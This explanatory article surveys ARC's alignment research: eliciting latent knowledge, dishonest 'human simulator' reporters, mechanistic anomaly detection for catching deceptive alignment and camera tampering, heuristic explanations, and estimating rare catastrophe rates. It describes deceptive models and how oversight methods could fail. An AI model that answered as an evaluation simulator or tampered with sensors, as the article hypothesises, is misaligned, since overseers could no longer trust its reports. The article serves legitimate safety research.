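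The predictor might learn to translate between the two methods itself, for example by converting objects into cells when it needs more detail, and the reporter could then use that translation. The Alignment Research Center replies that the hard cases are ones where translation is more complex than either method of prediction. In those cases, the predictor could gain more accuracy by using the same capacity to improve the new method, until it no longer needed the old one.

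Other entrants tried to detect the human simulator through the model of human reasoning it must contain. A second AI system should be able to use the reporter's internal activations to predict human behaviour, and developers could penalise any reporter for which this works. ARC's counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator, written so that anyone can run it but no one can feasibly recover how it works. Extracting a model of people from it would be harder than training one from scratch, so access to it wouldn't help the second system. If an ordinary human simulator is much simpler than the direct translator, an obfuscated one can be simpler too, and it would pass the test. The counterexample shows that such a reporter could get the best score, but not whether gradient descent could find one.

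Some proposals returned to improving people's judgement. Let H(n) be the judgement of an evaluator who has had n rounds of extra study, and suppose that H(n) is always right once n is large enough. Developers train the reporter on H(1) to H(N) and hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. It might instead learn H(M) for some M a little above N, which fits all the training data but still misses some tampering. Labelling each example with its n would prevent the reporter from using one evaluator for all of them. But the reporter would then be modelling the process that produced the labels, and its behaviour would be unpredictable for values of n that the process could never produce.

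None of these counterexamples shows that training would produce a human simulator in practice. Christiano and colleagues would respond to being handed a powerful model with little warning by training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating an action as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. They thought this might well work when the difficulty was translation, but would almost certainly fail for large models that do their own learning or planning internally. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible.

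### What feedback on answers can guarantee

The original report never defined ELK formally. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines it using causal influence diagrams. These are networks of variables, like Bayes nets, in which some variables are an agent's decisions and others are the rewards it receives. In one example, an AI system reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. If the developers can't observe sunshine, they can't directly check answers about it, so the diagram can't have an arrow from sunshine to the reward.

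An answer about a variable Y is truthful if it gives Y's actual value. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable:

> Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ

Here Pr_A stands for the agent's own probabilities. A football referee who trusts a 99% accurate linesman will occasionally make an honest but wrong call.

Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine Y. The result holds in almost all environments where the best way to act depends on the state of the world and the agent's answer affects only its reward. Developers who could reward true answers in every situation would then also be rewarding honesty.

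In practice, the evaluator that assigns rewards can be wrong. If its mistakes in training are predictable, so that the best guess about its verdict sometimes differs from the best guess about the truth, then every agent that maximises the training reward is dishonest. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a generalised human simulator. Random mistakes may not have this effect, since the agent can't learn to predict them.

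The impossibility theorem in the paper's title concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the answer that the evaluator believes. These always coincide in training, which creates the same ambiguity as in the maze where every door was red. An agent with the second goal therefore performs optimally, and the method may select it. Outside training, that agent repeats the evaluator's mistakes.

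The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, which fails if training penalizes complexity or computation time, or if gradient descent tends to favor honest agents. It shows only that a dishonest agent is possible, without giving a probability. Friedl and colleagues assume that every agent makes perfect use of its model of the world, so the computation this takes plays no part in the result. They also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes ontology mismatch, the problem that defeated imitative generalization. So even without that problem, feedback on answers can't guarantee honesty by itself.

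The theorem does not cover methods that also look at how the reporter arrives at its answers. The approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues was one of these. If a reporter is asked where the diamond is at 10 minutes and again at 11, its answers will usually agree. A direct translator's answers agree because something inside the predictor connects the diamond's position at one time to its position at the next, whereas a human simulator's agree because it looked for a story that a person would find consistent. Training might favour the right kind of reason if the overseer learned the reasons along with the reporter, but Christiano and colleagues could not yet say what a reason was. The Alignment Research Center's later plan, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, no longer depends on the model answering questions. An estimator would work out how often the model will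 cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model until that estimate was acceptably small.

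## Can an explanation be learned alongside the model it explains?

By late 2022, ARC had largely moved from trying to make reporters honest with penalties to studying the reasons behind a model's predictions. In the SmartVault, the model predicts the same picture for a real diamond and a doctored camera, but through different internal computations. An overseer with a good explanation of the usual computation could check whether it covers a new prediction, without asking the model anything. The method is practical only if explanations are easy enough to find, and ARC hoped that developers could learn them alongside the model.

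### What the explanation is for

ARC calls this method mechanistic anomaly detection. The developers collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. They look for an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond in those cases, in terms of its weights and the kinds of input it receives, and check whether that explanation also accounts for each new prediction. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, which looks for unusual inputs, this one looks for unusual processing, so it would ignore a strange input that the model handles in the normal way and flag an ordinary input that the model processes in a new way.

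The method is also meant to catch deceptive alignment. Xu told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he wanted some guarantee that a system's behaviour in new situations comes from the same mechanisms as its behaviour in training.

Christiano works through a small example in *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022). A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears one square to the right and one square down after every four steps. Imaginary scientists watch the Game of Life through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A about 0.0001% of the time, but this happens 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often.

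The scientists don't know the rules of the game, but they train a model that reproduces the sensor readings. Internally, the model fills a grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputs what each sensor would report.

To explain the pattern, the scientists need what ARC calls a heuristic argument, which treats quantities as independent except where it identifies a connection. The crudest one treats every cell as independent at every step. This puts the share of live cells at 10%, then 5%, then about 0.75%, and gives no link between A and B. A better argument includes gliders. About 0.004% of positions in the starting grid contain a glider's five cells by chance, there is probably nothing in the glider's way, and the rules then carry it through A and, 100 steps later, through B. This gives a rate of about 0.004%, which is 40 times the rate under independence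 but less than half the true rate.

The same argument provides a test. When B next fires 100 steps after A, a program can check whether a glider's five cells appeared and whether their path was clear, even if nobody understands the argument. If either check fails, B fired by coincidence or through some other mechanism.

A realistic explanation would include several mechanisms. Suppose that gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and another pattern, the acorn, accounts for the remaining 0.01%. The scientists could flag any case that an explanation can leave out while still accounting for at least 99.9% of the correlation. This rule would flag acorns. But it would also flag a glider from a glider gun, a rare structure that emits one glider after another, because the explanation assumes that gliders form by chance at the start. So the rule would detect anomalies in general, although the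 scientists wanted to detect gliders.

The rule might even flag every new case, since each has some property X that was rare in training. Someone could split the explanation into "a glider crosses when X holds" and "a glider crosses when X doesn't hold", then drop the first half and still explain nearly all of the correlation. Christiano hoped to prevent this by allowing only parts of a single original explanation that never mentions X.

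These difficulties remain. According to the Alignment Research Center, nobody has managed to turn mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and by 2026 it had mostly been set aside.

### The argument from size

Christiano could write down the glider argument because he already knew about gliders. For a large neural network, a computer would have to search for the explanation, and ARC argues that this search might be feasible. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, has 175 billion parameters. ARC's simplest hope is that an explanation of one of its behaviours, such as the link between "happy" and "smile" in its outputs, would also fit in 175 billion parameters. A search might then find the explanation about as easily as training found the model.

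The argument is clearest for exhaustive search. Suppose developers find a model by trying every setting of 20 binary switches, which takes up to 2^20, or about a million, attempts. If the explanation also fits in 20 bits, trying every possible explanation takes at most about another million. If checking an explanation takes about as much compute as testing a model, oversight at most doubles the compute needed. But a 30-bit explanation could take about a billion attempts, 1,024 times as many as the model, and ten extra bits would multiply the search by the same factor for a model of any size.

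Exhaustive search is infeasible for real networks, so the argument also has to work for local search. Suppose a local search makes 1,000 improvements to a model and tries about 1,000 small changes to find each one, for about a million attempts in total. Picking one change out of 1,000 takes about ten bits. The overseer starts with a good explanation of the initial model and revises it after each improvement. If each revision takes at most ten bits, the overseer can also find all of them in about a million attempts.

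The bound has to hold at every step, not just on average. A single 40-bit revision would take about a trillion attempts, a million times as many as all of training. The same difficulty arose for the reporter when the predictor began to mix in a second way of predicting, and any sudden jump in what a network has learned could cause it.

ARC expects the argument to carry over to gradient descent. For that to happen, a short explanation has to exist, and small changes to a poor explanation also have to lead towards a better one.

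### When the explanation is longer than the model

ARC gives a counterexample to the premise that an explanation is never longer than the model it explains. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down. A correlation in the game might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, each alive or dead, which takes 250 bits to specify. Searching through all such patterns would take 2^50 (about a million billion) times as many attempts as searching through all 200-bit sets of rules. The gap in length has no upper limit, since a larger grid can contain larger patterns while the rules stay the same.

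ARC proposes looking for patterns by running the game. Gliders produce a noticeable correlation only because the model simulates so many cells that gliders often form by chance. A glider's five cells appear at roughly one position in 25,000, so an overseer that fills a grid at random and examines 100,000 positions should find about four. If a much rarer pattern required the overseer to simulate a trillion cells to find it, the model would also have to simulate about that many before the pattern affected its outputs.

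This is why ARC's conjecture counts the computation needed to run the model as well as to find it. A short program that runs for a long time can have a long explanation, and the overseer may then spend as much computation as the program does. ARC acknowledges that this sketch skips many complications. For instance, it leaves out how the overseer would recognise that a glider, out of everything on the grid, is what matters. ARC said only that the conjecture looked plausible and that it had found no clear counterexample.

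The search also suits anomaly detection, which requires the overseer to explain only what the model does often. It therefore doesn't matter that the search would miss a mechanism that never operates in training. If that mechanism ever produces an output, the explanation should fail to cover it, and the overseer can raise an alarm. This is much easier than finding a trigger in advance, because the overseer already has the suspicious input.

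### Can anything tell good actions from bad ones?

The plan assumes that some efficient procedure can tell good actions, which keep people safe, from bad actions, which tamper with sensors so that people look safe. ARC separately conjectures that if a model can predict in detail the consequences of both kinds of action, developers can efficiently find a discriminator, a function that tells them apart. A sufficiently specific explanation would provide a discriminator, so if finding a discriminator is intractable, finding such an explanation is too.

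If the conjecture is false, "eliciting latent knowledge" is the wrong description of the problem. Developers could have perfect labels for arbitrarily complex situations and still be unable to train an honest reporter, because no reporter they could find would compute the answer. In that sense the model wouldn't "know" that it was tampering with the camera, so there would be no knowledge to elicit. But a system that chose actions based on the video it predicted they would produce could still choose tampering. As keeping people safe became harder, tampering would make up a growing share of the actions that looked good.

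It seems strange that a model could predict the results of tampering without containing anything that distinguishes tampering from the real thing. The closest example in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* comes from testing whether numbers are prime. In the Fermat test, you pick a random number a smaller than n and divide a^n by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. All primes pass, and most other numbers fail within a few tries. For example, 9 fails when a = 2, because 2^9 is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9, so 9 isn't prime.

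However, a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number with no repeated prime factor passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. Primes and Carmichael numbers meet this condition for different reasons. A prime meets it trivially, because its only prime factor is itself, while 561 meets it by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

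Suppose people notice that many numbers pass the test and invent the concept of a prime to explain this. They then ask an AI system for a large prime with some further property, and the system searches for a number that has the property and passes the test. If the property is rare among primes but common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, people might explain smiling faces on a camera by the presence of happy people, ask a system to find actions that produce smiling faces on the camera, and get a doctored feed.

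One reader objected that this is a capability problem, because a system that has never encountered some way of tampering can't foresee it. Christiano replied that the system doesn't need to recognise a Carmichael number. It can run the test on random numbers until one passes, just as a planner can try actions until it predicts that one will look good. The danger arises when the ordinary laws the model learned already predict that tampering would work.

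Primes turned out to have an efficient discriminator. The Rabin–Miller test also checks square roots of 1. With n = 561 and a = 2, both 2^560 and 2^280 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, as they might for a prime. But 2^140 leaves 67, and 67² leaves 1. When n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1, so 561 must be composite. For any composite number, a random choice of a is reasonably likely to expose it this way.

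That supports the conjecture that discriminators exist, but not the claim that an overseer can find them. People had the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they first found efficient tests that reliably reject Carmichael numbers. ARC knows of no automatic way to turn the Fermat test into a stronger one. It would like to describe a stronger test as a small edit to the Fermat test, perhaps by pointing to certain parts and randomising them, so that the edit needs fewer parameters than the original test. It thinks this may be possible, although gradient descent might still learn one test more easily than the other.

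ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can tell apart. It didn't consider this strong evidence for the conjecture that all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable, because the conjecture covers every possible circuit and nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for mathematicians to try to settle it. Some circuits also respond to a hidden structure without spelling it out, as when a primality test shows that a number is composite without finding its factors. ARC put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of the conjecture is true and sufficient to rule out tampering.

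If this claim is false, methods other than ARC's also face problems. Interpretability can't help an overseer recognise tampering if no efficient procedure can recognise it. Debate and amplification would have to do without the opaque predictors that plan best, so they might remain safe but become uncompetitive. ARC's fallback options rely on other facts about tampering. Developers could add sensors until fooling them all was harder than doing the task. They could also try to build sensors that nobody can fool by accident, then look for signs that the part of the system that proposes actions is trying to fool them.

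### Facts that no analysis of the weights can explain

Even if discrimination is easy, the search for explanations needs a way to tell when to stop. This was the main worry of David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and then set out his objections in a series of posts that ARC recommends. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The full explanation includes the 2008 election and the history that led to it, but none of that is in the weights, so anyone analysing the network has to treat the pairing as a brute fact about the training data.

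If an explanation may include brute facts, though, one could be that the model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to. That explanation would be useless because it is equally true of a deceptive model during training. Matolcsi knew of no satisfactory way to separate acceptable brute facts from those that could conceal deception.

ARC's idea at the time was to score explanations so that a search with limited resources would deal with the important parts first. Matolcsi thought the search might use those resources on the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but hasn't learned any connection between the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards, so the search might use its resources rediscovering Newton's theory. The resources used to train the model don't limit how much it would take to discover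 things the model never learned, so the search could run out before it reached the deception.

Explanations that refer to goals are another difficulty. People who know nothing about a supermarket's deliveries still expect food on its shelves, because the staff are competent and their job is to stock them. Explaining a world full of agents without referring to their goals would take far too long. But "a competent AI system wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the camera's image equally well whether the system guards the diamond or tampers with the camera.

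Matolcsi also questioned whether explanations always exist. The Hadamard conjecture states that, for every multiple of 4, a square grid with that many rows can be filled with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple argument for why it should be. By the time he left ARC, he gave its full plan about a 0% chance of working, whereas he says his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls that it usually took outsiders only minutes to reach questions he couldn't answer, such as what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour.

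One commenter replied that gradient descent already makes the same choice, without instructions, when it memorises some facts and derives others from general rules. A search for explanations with the right loss might make the same choices as training did. Deception would then not count as a brute fact, since a deceptive model arrives at its good behaviour by reasoning from its goals. Matolcsi was not convinced, because training only has to make predictions accurate, while the search for explanations also has to expose any scheming reliably without wasting effort on other details that don't affect performance.

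Christiano gave a fuller answer in 2026, after ARC's plan had changed. ARC had once expected to treat some facts about computation as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything that follows from a program and its weights, and to allow brute facts only about data from the outside world.

ARC also no longer wants a separate explanation for each behaviour. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to learn a single explanation of about the same size during training, which would help an estimator answer typical questions about the network. To answer a very specific question that takes n bits to state, the estimator might need another n bits of advice. Unimportant details would take the estimator more computing time but wouldn't lengthen the explanation. Christiano thinks this removes the need to decide in advance which parts of the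 network's computation to prioritize.

For facts about the world, he would rely on a preference for simplicity. A network needs only a tiny part of its parameters to record that "Obama" follows "Barack". But the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that prefers simple facts wouldn't adopt it as an assumption. The Alignment Research Center gives another reason to treat data and models differently, which is that gradient descent has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the parameters of nature this way. Learning from samples is therefore acceptable for the data but not for the model.

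This is a better answer to where to draw the line than anything ARC had in 2025, but ARC has yet to test it. It also depends on observing the model as it is trained, which Matolcsi considered another weakness. Most cryptographers believe any program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that no one can learn anything from its finished code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could be obfuscated like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to record each structure as training creates it. The record would have to begin in pre-training, when the model is only learning to predict text. If a company had only an old base model that it kept adapting, ARC might have to ask it to train a new one from scratch.

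Christiano accepts that if an aligned system builds another AI system to do its work, ARC's plan doesn't guarantee that the second system will be aligned. The first system may be as unsure about this as people are. He is more concerned about whether explanations can be found at all. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he writes that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. These networks perform purely computational tasks and use no data from the outside world, so brute facts can't be the reason ARC is unable to explain them.

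## How could the claim be made precise, and how far has it been shown?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectured that explanations are no harder to find than models, but the conjecture didn't include a way to tell whether an explanation was good enough. In 2025, ARC settled on a test in which an algorithm uses the explanation to estimate some average property of the model. The explanation passes if the estimate is at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) introduces the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that every model has an explanation that passes this test.

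### Estimating how often a catastrophe would happen

ARC most wants to estimate the average rate at which a model will do something catastrophic. Developers would first build a catastrophe detector, C, which returns 1 if an output of the model M is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector could be a group of AI models that investigates each output carefully. This might be too slow to do for every output once the model is in use, so the developers would estimate the average of C(M(x)) over some distribution of inputs x during training. They would then train the model to lower this average while an adversary looks for distributions that raise it.

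A clever enough model might fool the detector, and ARC hopes to prevent this with mechanistic anomaly detection. Even with a perfect detector, estimating a very small average would still be a problem.

Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and we know from the model's structure that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6, or 10^-18. Someone who ran the model on random inputs would need about 10^18 runs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about a million runs for each, and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs in total.

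All of the saving comes from knowing that the conditions are independent. If they shared a cause that made the true rate 10^-9, the estimate would be a billion times too low, and three million runs would probably include no catastrophe to reveal the mistake.

### What the estimator has to do

The average of N random samples has an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the model's output. To match sampling, an estimator has to do as well in the time that N runs of the model would take. ARC's first version of the principle is roughly this:

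> For every network architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the network's parameters there is an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. For every N, G uses π to mechanistically estimate the network's average output in time O(N × the time of one run), with a squared error of at most Var/N, where Var is the variance of the output.

The claim needs the word "mechanistic" because without it, sampling would qualify as the estimator. ARC has no formal definition of the word, but loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average from the network's structure, while sampling infers it from examples.

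For example, suppose an explanation gives an estimated average output of 0 and contains no other information about the network. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2^n, because the runs cover only those 100 inputs and the explanation gives no structural reason to expect similar outputs on the others. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator can't return 1 until it has that explanation.

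Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says the rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. He also applies it to parts of a network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, the estimator must not assume they are correlated in general. It can pick inputs at random to examine closely, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative. Winer thinks this caution might help deal with deceptive alignment.

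ARC's researchers say that in practice they have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. Relying on these opinions may be enough for finding algorithms, but it makes the principle hard to refute, because a refutation would have to rule out every mechanistic estimator.

The idea that deduction can keep up with sampling isn't obvious, and ARC defends it with the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple calculation puts the circuit's average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect this difference with about 10,000 runs. The difference is too large to be chance, so something in the circuit must cause it, and an explanation can identify the cause.

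One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit share inputs. For example, in the formula "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)", each half is true for a quarter of inputs, so treating the halves as independent gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because both halves contain x₂. It may also be that only ten of the 100 bits matter, and that the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 ways to set them. The explanation only has to list the ten bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 cases. If it has time for only 512, it can check those and assume that half of the rest give 1. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give.

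That improvement is modest, which is why the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. Matching sampling isn't enough for rare catastrophes. If the true rate is 10^-18 and the estimator has time for a million runs, the principle allows a squared error of about 10^-24, or a typical error of 10^-12, which is a million times the true rate. An estimator that always returned zero would meet that standard. ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every possible network would do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit. The plan for preventing catastrophes depends on this expectation as well as on the principle.

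### Why the explanation can't just state the answer

ARC's first version has a loophole. The explanation could consist of the correct average, which the estimator would simply repeat.

To close it, ARC gives the network two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The estimator is given a context and has to work out the network's average output over x. Its error, averaged over random contexts, must match that of sampling. For a chess network, c might be a position and x the random numbers that decide how play continues, so the estimator would have to work out how often the network wins from c. The explanation can only be about as long as the network, which is far too short to list the answer for every position. It therefore has to describe something about how the network plays that helps with positions in general.

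ARC doesn't require the estimator to succeed in every context. A context could itself be a complicated program for the network to run, and an explanation written beforehand couldn't account for the structure of every such program.

### From existing explanations to findable ones

So far, the principle states only that a good explanation exists. That is no use to developers who can't find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version:

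One precise version of the claim is that every architecture has a single estimator G that works for all training algorithms. For each training algorithm T, there would also be an explaining algorithm E, with Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)). Using the explanation from E, G would match N random samples of the network from T, for every N. It would do so by mechanistic means, and on average over random contexts and training runs.

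The estimator is chosen before the training algorithm, so it must be able to use the explanations of all networks with that architecture. The explaining algorithm is chosen afterwards and can be designed for a particular T, such as stochastic gradient descent. The training and explaining algorithms receive the same random seed, which determines the initial weights and the choice of training data, so the explaining algorithm can follow the exact run that produced the network and build the explanation as the network develops. If it takes as long as training does, oversight doubles the computation needed, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

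This is the most precise form of the matching claim that ARC has offered. It holds that each training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm but gives no general way to derive one from the other, so a developer who changed the training method might need new research. The error is averaged over training runs, so a rare run could still produce a network whose explanation is badly wrong.

The version about existence is a special case in which both T and E have unlimited time, so T can choose the worst possible parameters and E can choose the most helpful explanation of them.

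Neither version requires the estimator to check that the explanation is true. Suppose T tries a huge number of random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. An explaining algorithm that observed the search can report this, but it has no short proof, so the estimator has to accept the report without checking it. ARC considered requiring explanations that the estimator could verify, but this could multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters in the network.

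### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's confidence that explanations exist comes from what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians expect every digit to appear equally often in π, though nobody has proved it. If 11% of the digits were 3s, there would have to be a reason, and nobody has seen any sign of one. Similarly, a network with random weights would almost never have as low a loss as a trained one, so ARC expects something about the trained network's structure to explain its performance.

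The principle allows for ordinary coincidences. As Hilton points out, ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, we should expect about ten of them to happen, and those ten don't need a reason.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) uses reversible circuits to state the idea precisely enough to be true or false. Every gate in a reversible circuit can be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit's input and output are each 3n bits long. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

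For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ended in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none would be roughly e^-1024, or 10^-445. But some circuits produce none for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns all the final zeros into ones.

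ARC conjectures that there is an efficient checker that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation and either accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, the checker would accept some reasonably short explanation, and for 99% of random circuits it would reject every explanation. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean, for example, that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt this. The 99% version is weaker because the checker may sometimes accept an explanation for a circuit that lacks the property.

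An earlier version of the conjecture used circuits that always output 1. ARC dropped it partly because a checker could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it always got 1, without needing an explanation. With the property that ARC chose, exceptions can be too rare to find this way. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, given a plausible extra assumption.

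ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A disproof might lead ARC to give up on explaining neural networks. But the conjecture limits only the length of explanations and the time needed to check them, so even a proof wouldn't show that anyone could find those explanations.

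### Results for random problems

ARC has mostly tested the matching sampling principle on problems that involve no training. One is to find what fraction of all directions in n-dimensional space lie within 90 degrees of every one of k random directions. Each of the k directions sets one condition, and ARC's algorithm adds these conditions one at a time. After each addition, it replaces its description of the remaining region with the best approximation by a simple polynomial, which keeps the description from becoming too complex. It then estimates the fraction by calculating the final polynomial's average exactly.

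A similar method estimates how many true/false assignments satisfy a random logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or x₄ or not x₇". Each clause rules out an eighth of all assignments, so a crude estimate is that a fraction (7/8)^k of them satisfy all k clauses. The true fraction differs because some clauses share variables. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports that both methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. ARC's method for the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s (a relative of the determinant in which every term has a plus sign) compares less well with sampling.

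ARC's strongest results are for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a simple function to it. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If a neuron's weighted sum follows the standard bell curve, calculus gives its average output after ReLU as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by sampling would take about 21,000 runs for a typical error of 1%.

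*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to whole networks with random weights. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of values in each layer, without running the network on any input. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the averages and covariances and continues with more complicated relationships between neurons. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation and, in wide enough networks, gives a better estimate of the expected output.

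They prove that their basic method matches sampling as networks get wider, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. An improved version reaches a squared error of ε² in time O(n/ε²), where n is the number of neurons in each layer. Sampling takes O(n²/ε²), so the improved version is faster by a factor of n, provided that ε² is at most about 1/n².

In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, Wu and colleagues' method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 when the networks had two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 when they had four. They also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. For probabilities of around one in 570,000, their estimates were typically off by less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling would usually produce no such output and give an estimate of zero.

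Depth is the main weakness. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that they would outperform it again at greater widths. Nobody knows whether mechanistic methods can match sampling as depth keeps growing, or as the estimate for a network of fixed width has to become ever more precise. The comparisons also count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and ARC's unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

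In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a contest to improve these estimates, described in its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). Contestants may use any method, but ARC strongly expects the best one to be mechanistic. One first-phase entry, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), scored 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. It used the same fixed set of inputs for every network, so its choice of inputs did not depend on the structure of the network being estimated. The second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and closed to entries on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

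These successes test the estimator but not the explaining algorithm. Random weights have no learned structure to point out, so the explanation can be empty. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

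### Results for trained networks

In the simplest trained case ARC has studied, the network has one very wide hidden layer, and gradient descent trains only the weights after it. The method for random networks may fail here because it drops the more complicated relationships between neurons on the assumption that they are small, and training can make them large. ARC plans to record certain coefficients that describe the network's output as a polynomial in its inputs. These fit within the permitted length of the explanation if the hidden layer is wide enough, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside gradient descent. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from the coefficients. In 2025, ARC could do this by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but had no efficient method for less extreme cases.

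The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to explain some tiny networks completely. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that takes a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these that ARC describes has ten parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to pick the smaller. Its choice depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the network is always right. In the other two, it would be right if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes on about 1 in 13,000 inputs. This estimate is very close to the measured error rate, and ARC reached it with a handful of calculations, whereas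 sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

Checking every region like this quickly becomes impractical because the number of regions can grow exponentially with sequence length. For a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and the resulting method roughly matched sampling.

ARC could not do the same for a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. Some of them track the largest number so far with one recent number left out, which is useful because when the number left out is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second largest. Using this principle, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other neurons in the trained network have dense connections that ARC could not interpret, and small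 errors in its approximations add up. The partial account therefore does not give an estimate of the network's accuracy that can compete with sampling. ARC would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough.

The AlgZoo networks were still unexplained in August 2026, when Christiano wrote in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that explaining them would be "a huge milestone". One commenter claimed in reply to have explained the 432-parameter network, but the evidence is in a private repository. The commenter's figure for the network's accuracy also matches a sampled figure to six decimal places, which is a reason for caution because an independent calculation would normally differ from the sampled figure by at least the sampling error.

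### Christiano's bet

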